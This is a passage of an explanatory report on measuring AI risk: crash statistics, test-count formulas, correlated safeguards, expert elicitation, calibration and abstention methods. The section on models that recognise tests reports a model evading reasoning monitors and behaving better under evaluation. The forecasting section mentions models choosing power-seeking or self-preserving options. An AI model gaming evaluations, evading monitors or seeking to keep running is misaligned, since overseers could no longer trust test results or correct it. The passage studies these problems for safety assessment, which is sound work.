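Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, now has roughly the mileage that Kalra and Paddock had in mind. On 24 September 2026, Waymo published results covering its driving without a human driver up to the end of June. The total was 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

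| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver would have had on the same streets. The last row is based on only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true rate could by chance be nearly three times the recorded one, but that would still be far below the human rate.

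The human figure for all injuries is adjusted upward because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar result. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

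The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Even if nobody had died, its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. That calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, but Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, so years of safe driving with older versions could hide a fault in the newest one.

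The figures also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. They cover surface streets in cities without much snow, and exclude motorways because Waymo has driven few miles on them. The human benchmark is the average driver, so Waymo could beat it without meeting Britain's stricter standard. Waymo says the comparison does not establish whether its cars are "safe enough", which it judges for each software release before deployment.

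None of this evidence applies to other manufacturers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of tests needed by using what engineers already know. They start with a probability that the system is good, based on that knowledge, and update it with the test results.

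Suppose the hospital has strong evidence from similar hospitals and is 90% sure that no more than 1 draft in 10,000 is dangerous. To be cautious, it assigns the other 10% to a rate just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad assistant is most likely to pass the test. The odds that the assistant is good are then 9 to 1. The hospital wants to be at least 95% sure, which requires odds of at least 19 to 1.

A good assistant passes each test with probability 0.9999 and a bad one with probability 0.999, so each clean test multiplies the odds that the assistant is good by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. After 830 clean tests the odds reach 19 to 1. Without the prior evidence, the hospital would have needed over 2,000 more tests to reach the same odds.

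If the hospital were only 50% sure at the start, it would need about 3,270 clean tests. This is more than the simple formula requires because the 95% is now the probability that this assistant's failure rate is below the limit, which is harder to establish. Weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the number of tests needed, and a hospital that exaggerates its evidence will run fewer tests than it should. A vendor that says it is 90% sure of its product should be able to show a record of similar claims that turned out to be right.

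The method also doesn't remove the difficulty with extremely rare failures. If engineers want to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in a billion from 1 in 10 billion, 3,000 tests without a failure leave the odds almost unchanged, so nearly all the confidence in the result comes from the engineers' initial opinion. The invented hospital has no comparable record from elsewhere, so it relies on its 3,750 tests.

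### Extrapolating from the most dangerous questions

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was safe, which discards some information. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that received a safe answer once might receive a dangerous one on the fiftieth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures that did not occur in the test.

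For each question, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They then look at the questions with the highest values. The highest value in a sample of 10,000 questions will usually be greater than the highest in a sample of 100. The researchers found that each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant factor.

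Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous 1 in 100 patient messages produce a dangerous draft at least 0.1% of the time, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 at least 1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the factor is two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives −3.1, or about 5%, for the most dangerous 1 in 10,000. One more step gives −2.0, or about 13%, for the most dangerous 1 in 100,000. The hospital would have reason to expect a few seriously hazardous messages a year, even if it had not yet seen one.

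Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest values in a test set. In their main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

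The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test requests. This advantage is important because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. But an error of a factor of ten would turn an estimate of 2 injuries a year into 20 or 0.2. With errors that large, the method is better for warning a developer of a hidden problem than for showing that a system meets a risk tolerance.

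For most of this experiment, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute, although an attacker would be satisfied with any useful answer. In a smaller check with complete answers, they correctly forecast whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. They also tested whether instructions assigning the model an ordinary job, such as medical assistant, could lead it to choose options that increased its own power or kept it running. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 where no instruction in the test set had made the choice more likely than not.

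These experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now several generations old, and extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many questions as were tested. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of questions, but checking this directly would cost too much. They also assume that the questions asked in deployment come from the same source as the test questions.

### Unrepresentative and dependent test cases

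The hospital's bound relies on the same assumption, so it applies only to messages like the ones in its test. If the hospital had used questions written by its own staff, it would have measured the assistant on clear, correctly spelled messages. NIST recommends checking how well measurements from one context apply in another, and warns that collecting data to cover the whole range of use is often difficult and sometimes impossible. The hospital avoids much of this problem by drawing at random from three months of real messages, but its sample may contain few questions about winter flu if the test ran in summer.

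The hospital can find such gaps by comparing the test cases with actual use, by age, language, medicine and season, and then breaking down the results. NIST advises looking for pockets of failure that an average across all cases can hide. Suppose that 2% of messages come from patients with kidney disease. The hospital's test would include about 75 of their drafts, and if none were dangerous, the hospital could conclude only that fewer than about 1 in 20 such drafts are. To make a stronger claim about these patients, it would have to test more of their messages.

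Dependence between test cases is harder to notice. A team that wants 3,750 cases might write 375 messages and have a computer reword each of them ten times. If the assistant can answer one version correctly, it will probably handle all ten well, and if it can't, it may get all ten wrong. In the worst case the team has only 375 independent tests, and with graders who notice 80% of failures, its upper bound is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If versions of the same message nearly always pass or fail together, the team should count only the original messages as tests.

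### Users who search for failures

A random sample of messages gives a failure rate for ordinary users, but some people will deliberately look for requests that make the system fail. A patient who wants a higher dose of a sleeping tablet may reword the request until the assistant agrees. As with xAI's limit on restricted queries, the chance of at least one failure grows with repeated attempts. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, give a 95% chance of at least one such answer. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the overall risk can be high even when no single request is likely to succeed.

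Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may succeed more often than the first. A developer can check for this by hiring skilled people to attack the system and comparing their success rate with the failure rate in random tests. If they find failures in a day that thousands of ordinary messages did not reveal, the ordinary failure rate is a poor guide to misuse. The failure rate under attack is hard to bound. If 10,000 determined attempts all fail, the developer can claim a success rate below about 3 in 10,000 only for attackers with similar skill, tools and time.

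Automated searches can also mislead. Jones and colleagues note that a search may find a failure so rare that no user would ever encounter it, or miss a common one because it covered the wrong inputs.

### Models that change after the test

A test result applies only to the version the engineers tested. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a model maintained by another company, which may update it without notice. The hospital's contract fixes the model version, but a new medicines reference or changed instructions can also alter the drafts.

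The hospital can watch for unannounced changes by recording version numbers and regularly asking the assistant the same 300 questions. If a change introduced an error in 1 draft in 100, this check would have a 95% chance of producing at least one bad draft. For an error in 1 draft in 1,000, the chance would be about 26%. The check can show that something has changed, but a clean result is far too weak as evidence that the original claim still holds.

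Repairing the system would also restart the count of clean tests from zero. If the graders had found a dangerous draft and the engineers had corrected its cause, the hospital would have had a new system to test. It would have needed fresh messages, because the engineers would have adjusted the system to pass the old ones.

### Models that recognise tests

The zero-failure formula is valid only if *p* is the same in testing and in use. A model that can tell the two apart may fail at a different rate in each. OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations.

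A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would in ordinary use. But if it behaves differently, the test results can badly misrepresent how often it fails. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 100 cases in ordinary use, but once in 100,000 when it recognises a test, would have about a 97% chance of getting through 2,995 tests it recognised without a failure. Running more tests of the same kind would only increase the developer's false confidence.

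Developers can search the reasoning that a model writes before it answers for remarks about being tested. This evidence is incomplete because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Developers can check more directly by giving the model matched cases, some with obvious signs of a test and others as close as possible to real work. If the model behaves better in the obvious tests, the developer should not rely on the results of those tests.

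The hospital's method gives the model few clues that it is being tested, because the messages came from real patients through the same software that the assistant will use after release. A developer testing whether a model would help with a biological attack can't easily copy this method, because real requests of that kind are rare and the model may be able to detect that a request is invented.

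## Estimating the risk that remains after safeguards

The invented hospital's tests gave it a bound on dangerous drafts, but its tolerance is a limit on serious injuries. To connect the two, the hospital has to trace a dangerous draft from the assistant, past the pharmacist, to the patient, and put a number on each step. It can get some of these numbers by counting and others by testing, but it has to rely on judgement for at least one.

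### The hospital's calculation

All the figures are invented:

| Link in the chain | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a year | 200,000 | The hospital's records |
| Drafts that are dangerous | At most 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound from 3,750 graded drafts |
| Dangerous drafts that the pharmacist misses | 1 in 10 | Pharmacists caught 45 of 50 planted errors |
| Missed drafts that seriously injure the patient | 1 in 10 | Judgement of doctors and pharmacists |

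The assistant writes up to 200 dangerous drafts a year. Pharmacists miss 20 of them, and 2 of those injure someone, so the system just meets the limit of 2 injuries a year. If every draft went straight to the patient, the same 200 drafts would cause 20 injuries. The hospital is therefore assuming that its pharmacists prevent 18 injuries a year, and its evidence for this is a test with 50 planted errors.

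A sample of 50 drafts is small. Pharmacists who catch only 80% of dangerous drafts would still have about a 5% chance of catching 45 or more out of 50, so the lower 95% confidence bound on their catch rate is about 80%. At that rate they would miss 40 dangerous drafts a year, and 4 patients would be seriously injured. The hospital promised to show with 95% confidence that it meets its limit, so it has to use the lower bound, and at that bound it does not meet the limit.

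Strictly, the figure of 4 injuries may not reach 95% confidence. Each of the two bounds behind it has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. To reach 95% overall, the hospital could use a 97.5% bound for each link, which would raise the result to about 5.4 injuries. The 80% catch rate it assumed for its graders is also a bound, with its own small chance of being wrong.

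This method is cautious because it assumes that both rates are near their worst plausible values at once. A Monte Carlo simulation avoids that by drawing thousands of combinations of the two rates, favouring those that fit the test results, and calculating the injuries for each. If the hospital treats every rate as equally likely before testing, the simulation gives an average of about 0.8 injuries a year, and 95% of the combinations give fewer than about 2.5. A different starting assumption would change both figures. The service may well be safer than its limit requires, but the hospital hasn't shown that it is.

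The hospital could instead measure the first two links together by grading replies that the pharmacist has approved. It would have to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 approved replies is dangerous. If graders notice 80% of failures, they would have to read about 37,450 replies without finding a dangerous one. That would take 2,500 hours, compared with 250 hours for the original test. Measuring the links separately saves most of that work, but the hospital then has to combine the results correctly.

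### Why safeguards cannot simply be multiplied

The pharmacists' miss rate belongs in the chain only if it applies to the drafts the assistant actually gets wrong. Suppose all 50 planted errors were visible in the text, but a fifth of the real errors come from gaps in the patient's record, and the pharmacist works from the same incomplete record. If pharmacists miss 80% of those errors and 10% of the rest, they miss 48 of the 200 dangerous drafts, and the estimate rises from 2 injuries to 4.8.

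The same problem affects any stack of safeguards. Take two automatic filters that each miss 1% of dangerous drafts. If they fail independently, they jointly miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each filter's misses has a cause that defeats the other filter as well. If each filter's miss rate is *p*, then

*joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

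With *p* = 1% and β = 10%, shared causes contribute 0.1% and independent misses about 0.008%. Together the filters miss about 0.11%, eleven times what multiplying their individual miss rates would give. A third filter with the same weakness would remove nearly all of the independent misses but none of those from shared causes.

The effect can be far larger with many layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in 10 if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively conclude that many of them would fail under the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't supply a value for β.

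Experiments show that separately built software shares faults. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program without consulting each other, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI. In a million tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The failures clustered where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Having three versions vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

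AI systems that check other AI systems have a similar weakness. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested pairs of safeguards on 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two AI checkers each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% would have got past both. When an AI checker was paired with a set of fixed text-matching rules, their misses were close to independent. Yang did not include attackers who adapt to the safeguards, and such attackers would look for actions that both layers miss.

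A weaker safeguard of a different kind can therefore reduce risk more than a stronger copy of an existing one. Software that checks for drug interactions will miss the same conflicts as the hospital's pharmacist when both read the same incomplete record. Asking patients what else they take adds information that the record lacks. The hospital can measure the joint miss rate by running both safeguards on the same planted errors, but this takes many cases when joint misses are rare. At a joint rate of 0.11%, 10,000 planted errors would produce only about 11 joint misses. Organisations that can't run a test that large have to assume a value for β and should say where they got it.

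### Reviewers who have less to find

A human reviewer's miss rate can also depend on how often the system makes errors. For example, a pharmacist who rarely finds an error may stop reading closely. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a related pattern that psychologists call the prevalence effect.

This can cancel the benefit of a better model. If a new version of the hospital's assistant halves the number of dangerous drafts from 200 to 100, but pharmacists start missing 20% of them instead of 10%, the expected number of injuries stays at 2. The hospital would see fewer reported errors and could easily conclude that the service had become safer.

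The planted-error test has to reproduce this condition. If the hospital put its 50 errors into a batch of 200 drafts, the pharmacists would see one every few minutes and soon realise they were being tested. Spreading the errors over several months of ordinary work would give a more accurate figure, provided the software stops any planted error from reaching a patient. The result would still cover only the pharmacists' first months with the assistant, so the hospital can't assume it holds in the third year.

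### Asking experts for the missing numbers

The hospital cannot test the last link, the chance that a missed dangerous draft injures the patient, without letting patients come to harm. It can instead ask people with relevant experience, using a procedure called expert elicitation. In this example, five doctors and pharmacists each write down a best guess with a lowest and highest plausible value, compare their reasons, and then answer again. Their best guesses run from 1 in 30 to 1 in 5, and the hospital uses 1 in 10. If the true chance is 1 in 5, every estimate above doubles. The 95% bounds do not cover this error, because they account only for random variation in the tests.

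The hospital can check the judgement that 1 dangerous reply in 10 injures someone against its own history. Before it had an assistant, its pharmacists caused about 3 injuries a year. At 1 injury per 10 dangerous replies, that implies they sent about 30 dangerous replies a year. If a review of old replies suggested 100 a year instead, the true chance of injury would be closer to 3 in 100.

Researchers have begun to use elicitation for risks from the most capable models, where several steps in the estimate depend on judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers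 first used crime statistics, past cases and expert review to estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty.

Their worked example, without AI, is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The targets are small and medium-sized companies:

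*10 criminal groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million damage = about $102 million a year*

The inputs are rough. To get 10 groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services and cut the number down with four successive estimates, such as the share that attack companies of this size. They consider anywhere from 1 to 40 groups and 75 to 500 attempts plausible. The yearly loss would be under $2 million if the groups, attempts and damage were all at the bottom of their ranges, and over $2 billion if all were at the top. The factors are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the estimate of $102 million is still very uncertain. As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransom income implied by their model to cover all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million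 for 2024.

To estimate the effect of AI on this kind of attack, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts answered privately, discussed their reasons online and answered again. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, one attack model could require 50 estimates from each expert, and the process took weeks or months. For the other eight attack models, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security specialists. They then combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, taking all the factors in each run from the same expert so that one expert's optimistic estimates were not mixed with another's pessimistic ones.

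The results suggest that the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine kinds of attack. The estimate fell in the other two, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which cut off the highest values. Human and simulated experts both assessed only one attack model, for which the humans predicted much larger increases, in places more than ten times as large. The humans' average was above the middle half of their distribution, so a minority of very high values accounted for much of it. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value they had been shown, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

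Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have already got past the AI system's safeguards, so a developer would have to multiply the estimates by the chance of that happening to get the residual risk. The models also leave out new defences and entirely new kinds of attack.

### A score of 0.18 against a threshold of 0.25

A precise risk score can still contain very little information. Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, give the example of an organisation that sets a risk threshold of 0.25 for an AI system, estimates its risk score at 0.18, and accepts the system because the score is below the threshold.

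The example doesn't specify what the score measures. A score of 0.18 could mean 0.18 deaths a year, which is about one death every five and a half years, or it could mean that 18% of documents are put in the wrong folder, which few people would mind. A reader also can't tell whether a score of 0.36 would be twice as bad, who bears the risk, or what period it covers.

The example also lacks a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the score is a failure rate of 0.18, from 18 failures in 100 tests. The upper 95% bound would be about 0.255, and the system would fail. With 180 failures in 1,000 tests, the score would be the same, but the bound would be about 0.20 and the system would pass.

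Lee and colleagues use this only to illustrate statistical reasoning. Elsewhere they ask for a confidence interval when a risk rate is compared with a threshold. They also describe a trial in which an AI model replaced one of two reviewers of bids for government contracts. The reviewers' inconsistency was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two people. Lee and colleagues at least describe what these figures measure, but consistency doesn't establish safety, since two reviewers can agree on a wrong decision.

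### Adding up different harms

If the mistakes that pharmacists introduce while editing good drafts cause another 0.3 serious injuries a year, the hospital's optimistic estimate rises from 2 to 2.3 and no longer meets the limit. Expected numbers of the same kind of harm from different routes can be added even if the harms tend to occur together, but the total covers only the routes that somebody thought of.

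The chance of a very bad year can't be added so simply. An average of 2 injuries a year could mean one or two injuries in most years, or one faulty update every 20 years that injures 40 people. Murray and colleagues point out that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. For the hospital, that could be the chance of more than ten injuries in a month, which depends heavily on whether the injuries share a cause.

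Harms of different kinds have no natural common unit. Murray and colleagues express everything in dollars for simplicity, although they note that an attack on critical infrastructure may kill people. Another method is a weighted sum. If the hospital gave 100 points to a serious injury and 1 point to a breach of privacy, preventing 100 breaches would make up for seriously injuring one more patient. The weights are ethical judgements, and a reader who sees only the total can't examine them.

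Ziosi and colleagues find little research on whether established methods of adding up risks suit the most capable AI models, whose harms range from financial loss to violations of rights. Developers' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and don't state the total. The hospital would do better to set a separate limit for each kind of harm, add only harms measured in the same unit, and show the results side by side. Whoever judges the overall risk then has to weigh the different harms openly.

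### Whether an uncertain number is better than none

Supporters of quantitative estimates argue that giving even a rough number exposes assumptions that a verbal rating can hide. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may disagree by a factor of a hundred without noticing. If they each estimate every step in the same chain, they can see that they agree about the damage but differ on the number of attackers, and look for evidence on that point. Murray and colleagues make this case, and add that developers can't know how much their safeguards reduce risk unless they measure it. The nuclear power and aviation industries also began with crude estimates and took decades to improve them.

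Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can compress uncertainty and create false precision, particularly when people use them to compare different fields or allocate resources. Discrimination is hard to express as a clear estimate, and there is no relevant history from which to estimate the risk of losing control over an AI system. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that even data on cyberattacks is scarce, because many organisations keep their breaches private.

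Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses of a risk estimate. An estimate with a wide range can still show which link deserves attention, or that one safeguard prevents far more harm than another. It can show that the risk is within tolerance only if the whole plausible range is below the limit, with some margin for shared causes of failure and routes to harm that the estimate missed. If the limit falls inside the range, the organisation has not shown that the risk is acceptable, even if its best guess is low.

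The hospital is in that position, and the calculation is still useful to it. Collecting more data on the same pharmacists may not be enough, because if they really miss 1 dangerous draft in 10, a larger sample won't bring the bound below that rate. Suppose the hospital redesigned the checking screen and pharmacists then caught 190 of 200 planted errors. With 97.5% bounds for both links, the estimate would fall from 5.4 to about 2.2 injuries a year, still slightly above the limit. The hospital would also have to reduce the number of dangerous drafts, for example by having the assistant pass the messages it handles badly to a pharmacist without drafting a reply.

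## Recognising cases beyond the system's knowledge

The invented hospital's software has to identify difficult messages before the assistant can pass them to a pharmacist. Staff can write rules for the limits they already know about, such as medicines missing from the approved list. For the rest, the software needs a score that tends to be higher when a draft is more likely to be wrong. Above a set threshold, the assistant abstains, meaning it declines to answer and hands the case to a person.

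### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. Testers check this by sorting answers into bands and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. If the assistant gives 1,000 drafts a confidence of about 90% and graders find 820 of them correct, it is overconfident by 8 percentage points in that band. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over all the bands:

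*expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × gap in the band)*

Engineers can often narrow the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy without retraining the model. In temperature scaling, for example, they divide the model's raw scores by a single number to make overconfident probabilities less extreme. They choose that number using cases kept out of training.

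A calibrated system can still be useless for deciding what to hand over. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 drafts are safe and the assistant assigns 99.9% confidence to all of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but the hospital can't use its confidence scores to tell the dangerous draft from the others. High confidence also takes a lot of data to check. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts in the 99.9% band are dangerous would take roughly 3,000 drafts from that band, all of them safe.

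Calibration measured on one kind of case may not hold for another. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) by giving classifiers increasingly distorted inputs. The models' confidence became less reliable as the distortion grew, even after calibration on undistorted data.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify inputs that differ from the data engineers used to build and test the system. Some detectors use the model's own scores. For example, a program that identifies birds gives each species a probability, and if even the highest is low, the picture may be unfamiliar. But the probabilities have to add up to 100% across the species the program was built to identify, so it can still give "robin" a probability of 99% when the picture shows an apple.

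Other detectors turn each input into a list of numbers representing its features and measure how far a new input lies from the nearest training examples. This can catch an unfamiliar input even when the system is confident in its answer. It works less well when small differences matter. Two patient messages that differ only in the name of one medicine may lie very close together, even though they need completely different advice.

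Both kinds of detector raise false alarms. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Suppose 1% of the hospital's 200,000 messages a year are unfamiliar and a detector with this threshold catches 90% of them. It would flag 1,800 unfamiliar messages and miss 200, but it would also flag 9,900 familiar ones. Neither kind of detector helps with familiar questions whose right answer has changed.

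There is also a mathematical limit on what a detector can learn from familiar data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) identifies a condition that out-of-distribution detection must meet to be learnable, and proves that detection is not learnable in several scenarios. Under the standard theory the paper uses, a task is learnable if an algorithm with enough examples will very probably come close to the lowest achievable error. The paper develops results that Zhen Fang and other colleagues first published in 2022.

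A simplified example shows why. The hospital trains a detector on a million ordinary messages. Next year, the messages that closely resemble ordinary questions about insulin may all be about insulin, or some may be about a new injection. The training data are the same in both cases, so the detector will treat those messages the same way and be wrong in one case.

Fang and colleagues add that some conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that detection works reasonably well in practice and show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability. Roughly, this standard lets the number of examples needed vary from problem to problem, with no single number that is enough for all of them, so an engineer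 relying on it may not know in advance how many are enough. A detector can still be worth having, but a vendor who promises that it will catch unfamiliar inputs in general should have to say what kinds of input the promise assumes and show results on kinds that its engineers did not use in development.

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers the cases it is surest of and abstains on the rest. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best place to draw the line, in work published in 1957 and 1970. If an answer has probability *p* of being wrong, giving it costs *p* × the cost of an error on average, while abstaining has a fixed cost. The system should therefore abstain when

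*p > cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error*

If the hospital considers a dangerous draft 500 times as bad as a hand-over, it should hand over every message with more than a 1 in 500 chance of producing a dangerous draft. No other rule gives fewer dangerous drafts for the same number of hand-overs, provided the probabilities are correct. An assistant that estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000 when it is actually 1 in 100 would keep messages it should hand over.

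To see what abstention achieves, engineers plot risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is its failure rate on those cases. In the hospital's invented example, starting from the upper bound of 200 dangerous drafts a year, the curve might look like this:

| Coverage | Messages handed over | Dangerous drafts left | Rate among remaining drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
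| 100% | 0 | 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 20,000 | 120 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 80% | 40,000 | 80 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 60% | 80,000 | 50 | 1 in 2,400 |

The first 20,000 hand-overs remove 80 dangerous drafts, but the last 40,000 remove only 30. If the score were worthless, using it would be no better than choosing messages at random, and the rate of dangerous drafts among the remaining messages would stay at 1 in 1,000 however many the hospital handed over. A vendor who quotes a low error rate without the coverage may have achieved that rate by having the system decline most of the work.

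### Conformal risk control

A threshold that worked well on past cases may do worse on new ones, partly because the engineer picked it for those past results. Conformal methods include a margin for this. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues present a general version in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022).

The hospital first defines a loss for each message, which can be at most *B*. Here the loss is 1 if the assistant keeps the message and its draft contains an error, and 0 otherwise, so *B* is 1. Graders then check the drafts for *n* calibration messages. The hospital has a setting, *λ*, that makes the assistant hand over more messages as it rises. It chooses the lowest *λ* for which

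*(n ÷ (n + 1)) × average loss at λ + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α*

where *α* is the highest average loss it will accept. The expected loss on the next message is then no more than *α*. The term *B* ÷ (*n* + 1) counts the next message as if it will turn out as badly as possible.

With 1,000 calibration messages and a target of 2%, the formula allows 19 errors. The hospital raises *λ* until the drafts the assistant keeps contain at most 19 errors. The guarantee holds even if the assistant's scores are badly calibrated, but with poor scores the hospital may have to hand over far more messages to reach the target.

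The loss on a message must never rise as *λ* rises. The hospital therefore counts errors per incoming message, because the error rate among the remaining drafts could rise if it handed over mostly good ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail for losses that both rise and fall as *λ* increases, because a search through many settings can find one that looks safe by luck. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such losses.

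The guarantee also holds only on average, across all messages and across the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. Errors could be rare for most patients but common for those with kidney disease. For a target of 1 dangerous draft in 2,000 messages, 1,999 calibration messages with no dangerous draft would satisfy the formula. But by the rule of three, that evidence gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 670. The hospital promised 95% confidence that the rate is within its tolerance, so it would need a stricter related method, such as Learn then Test.

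Finally, the new message has to be exchangeable with the calibration messages, meaning that they were all equally likely to arrive in any order. A flu season, a drug recall or a new group of patients can break this assumption. The guarantee is therefore weakest when inputs change, and NIST's demand that systems fail safely beyond their knowledge limits is largely about such cases. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) addresses gradual change by giving more weight to the calibration cases most relevant to the new one. Its guarantee loosens as the old and new data diverge, and the hospital would have to judge how different they were.

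### Comparing several answers from a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to words, which makes it hard to measure confidence in a reply's meaning. For example, "Take no more than eight tablets a day" and "the daily maximum is eight" mean the same thing, but each may have a low probability because there are many other ways to write it.

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed a measure called semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. The software asks the model the same question several times and groups answers that mean the same, using a second model to check whether each answer implies the other. It then calculates

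*semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all give the same dose, the entropy is 0. If five give one dose, three a second and two a third, it is about 1.03, and the assistant should probably hand the message over. In a long reply, the software has to compare separate claims, because ten drafts may agree about the dose and disagree about alcohol.

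The method detects answers that vary by chance. A model that learned an outdated dose may repeat it in all ten drafts, so the entropy would be 0 and the message would stay with the assistant. Generating ten drafts costs about ten times as much as generating one, which a hospital could afford more easily than a search engine company.

### Why models guess

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know", for example by finding questions it repeatedly gets wrong and teaching it to decline them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that common ways of scoring models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a test asks for a stranger's birthday, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance. Developers who train and select models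 for high scores on such tests therefore reward guessing.

They propose stating a confidence level *t* in the question and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a level of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.9, the same kind of threshold that Chow's rule sets.

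Kalai and colleagues also show that a model's initial training objectives would lead to errors even with error-free data, so better scoring can't remove every false statement. Penalties also work only if a model has some internal signal that it is likely to be wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports such a signal in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These models internally distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often failed to abstain on the unsolvable ones. This is encouraging because it suggests that part of the problem is what models learn to do with information they already have.

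### AbstentionBench

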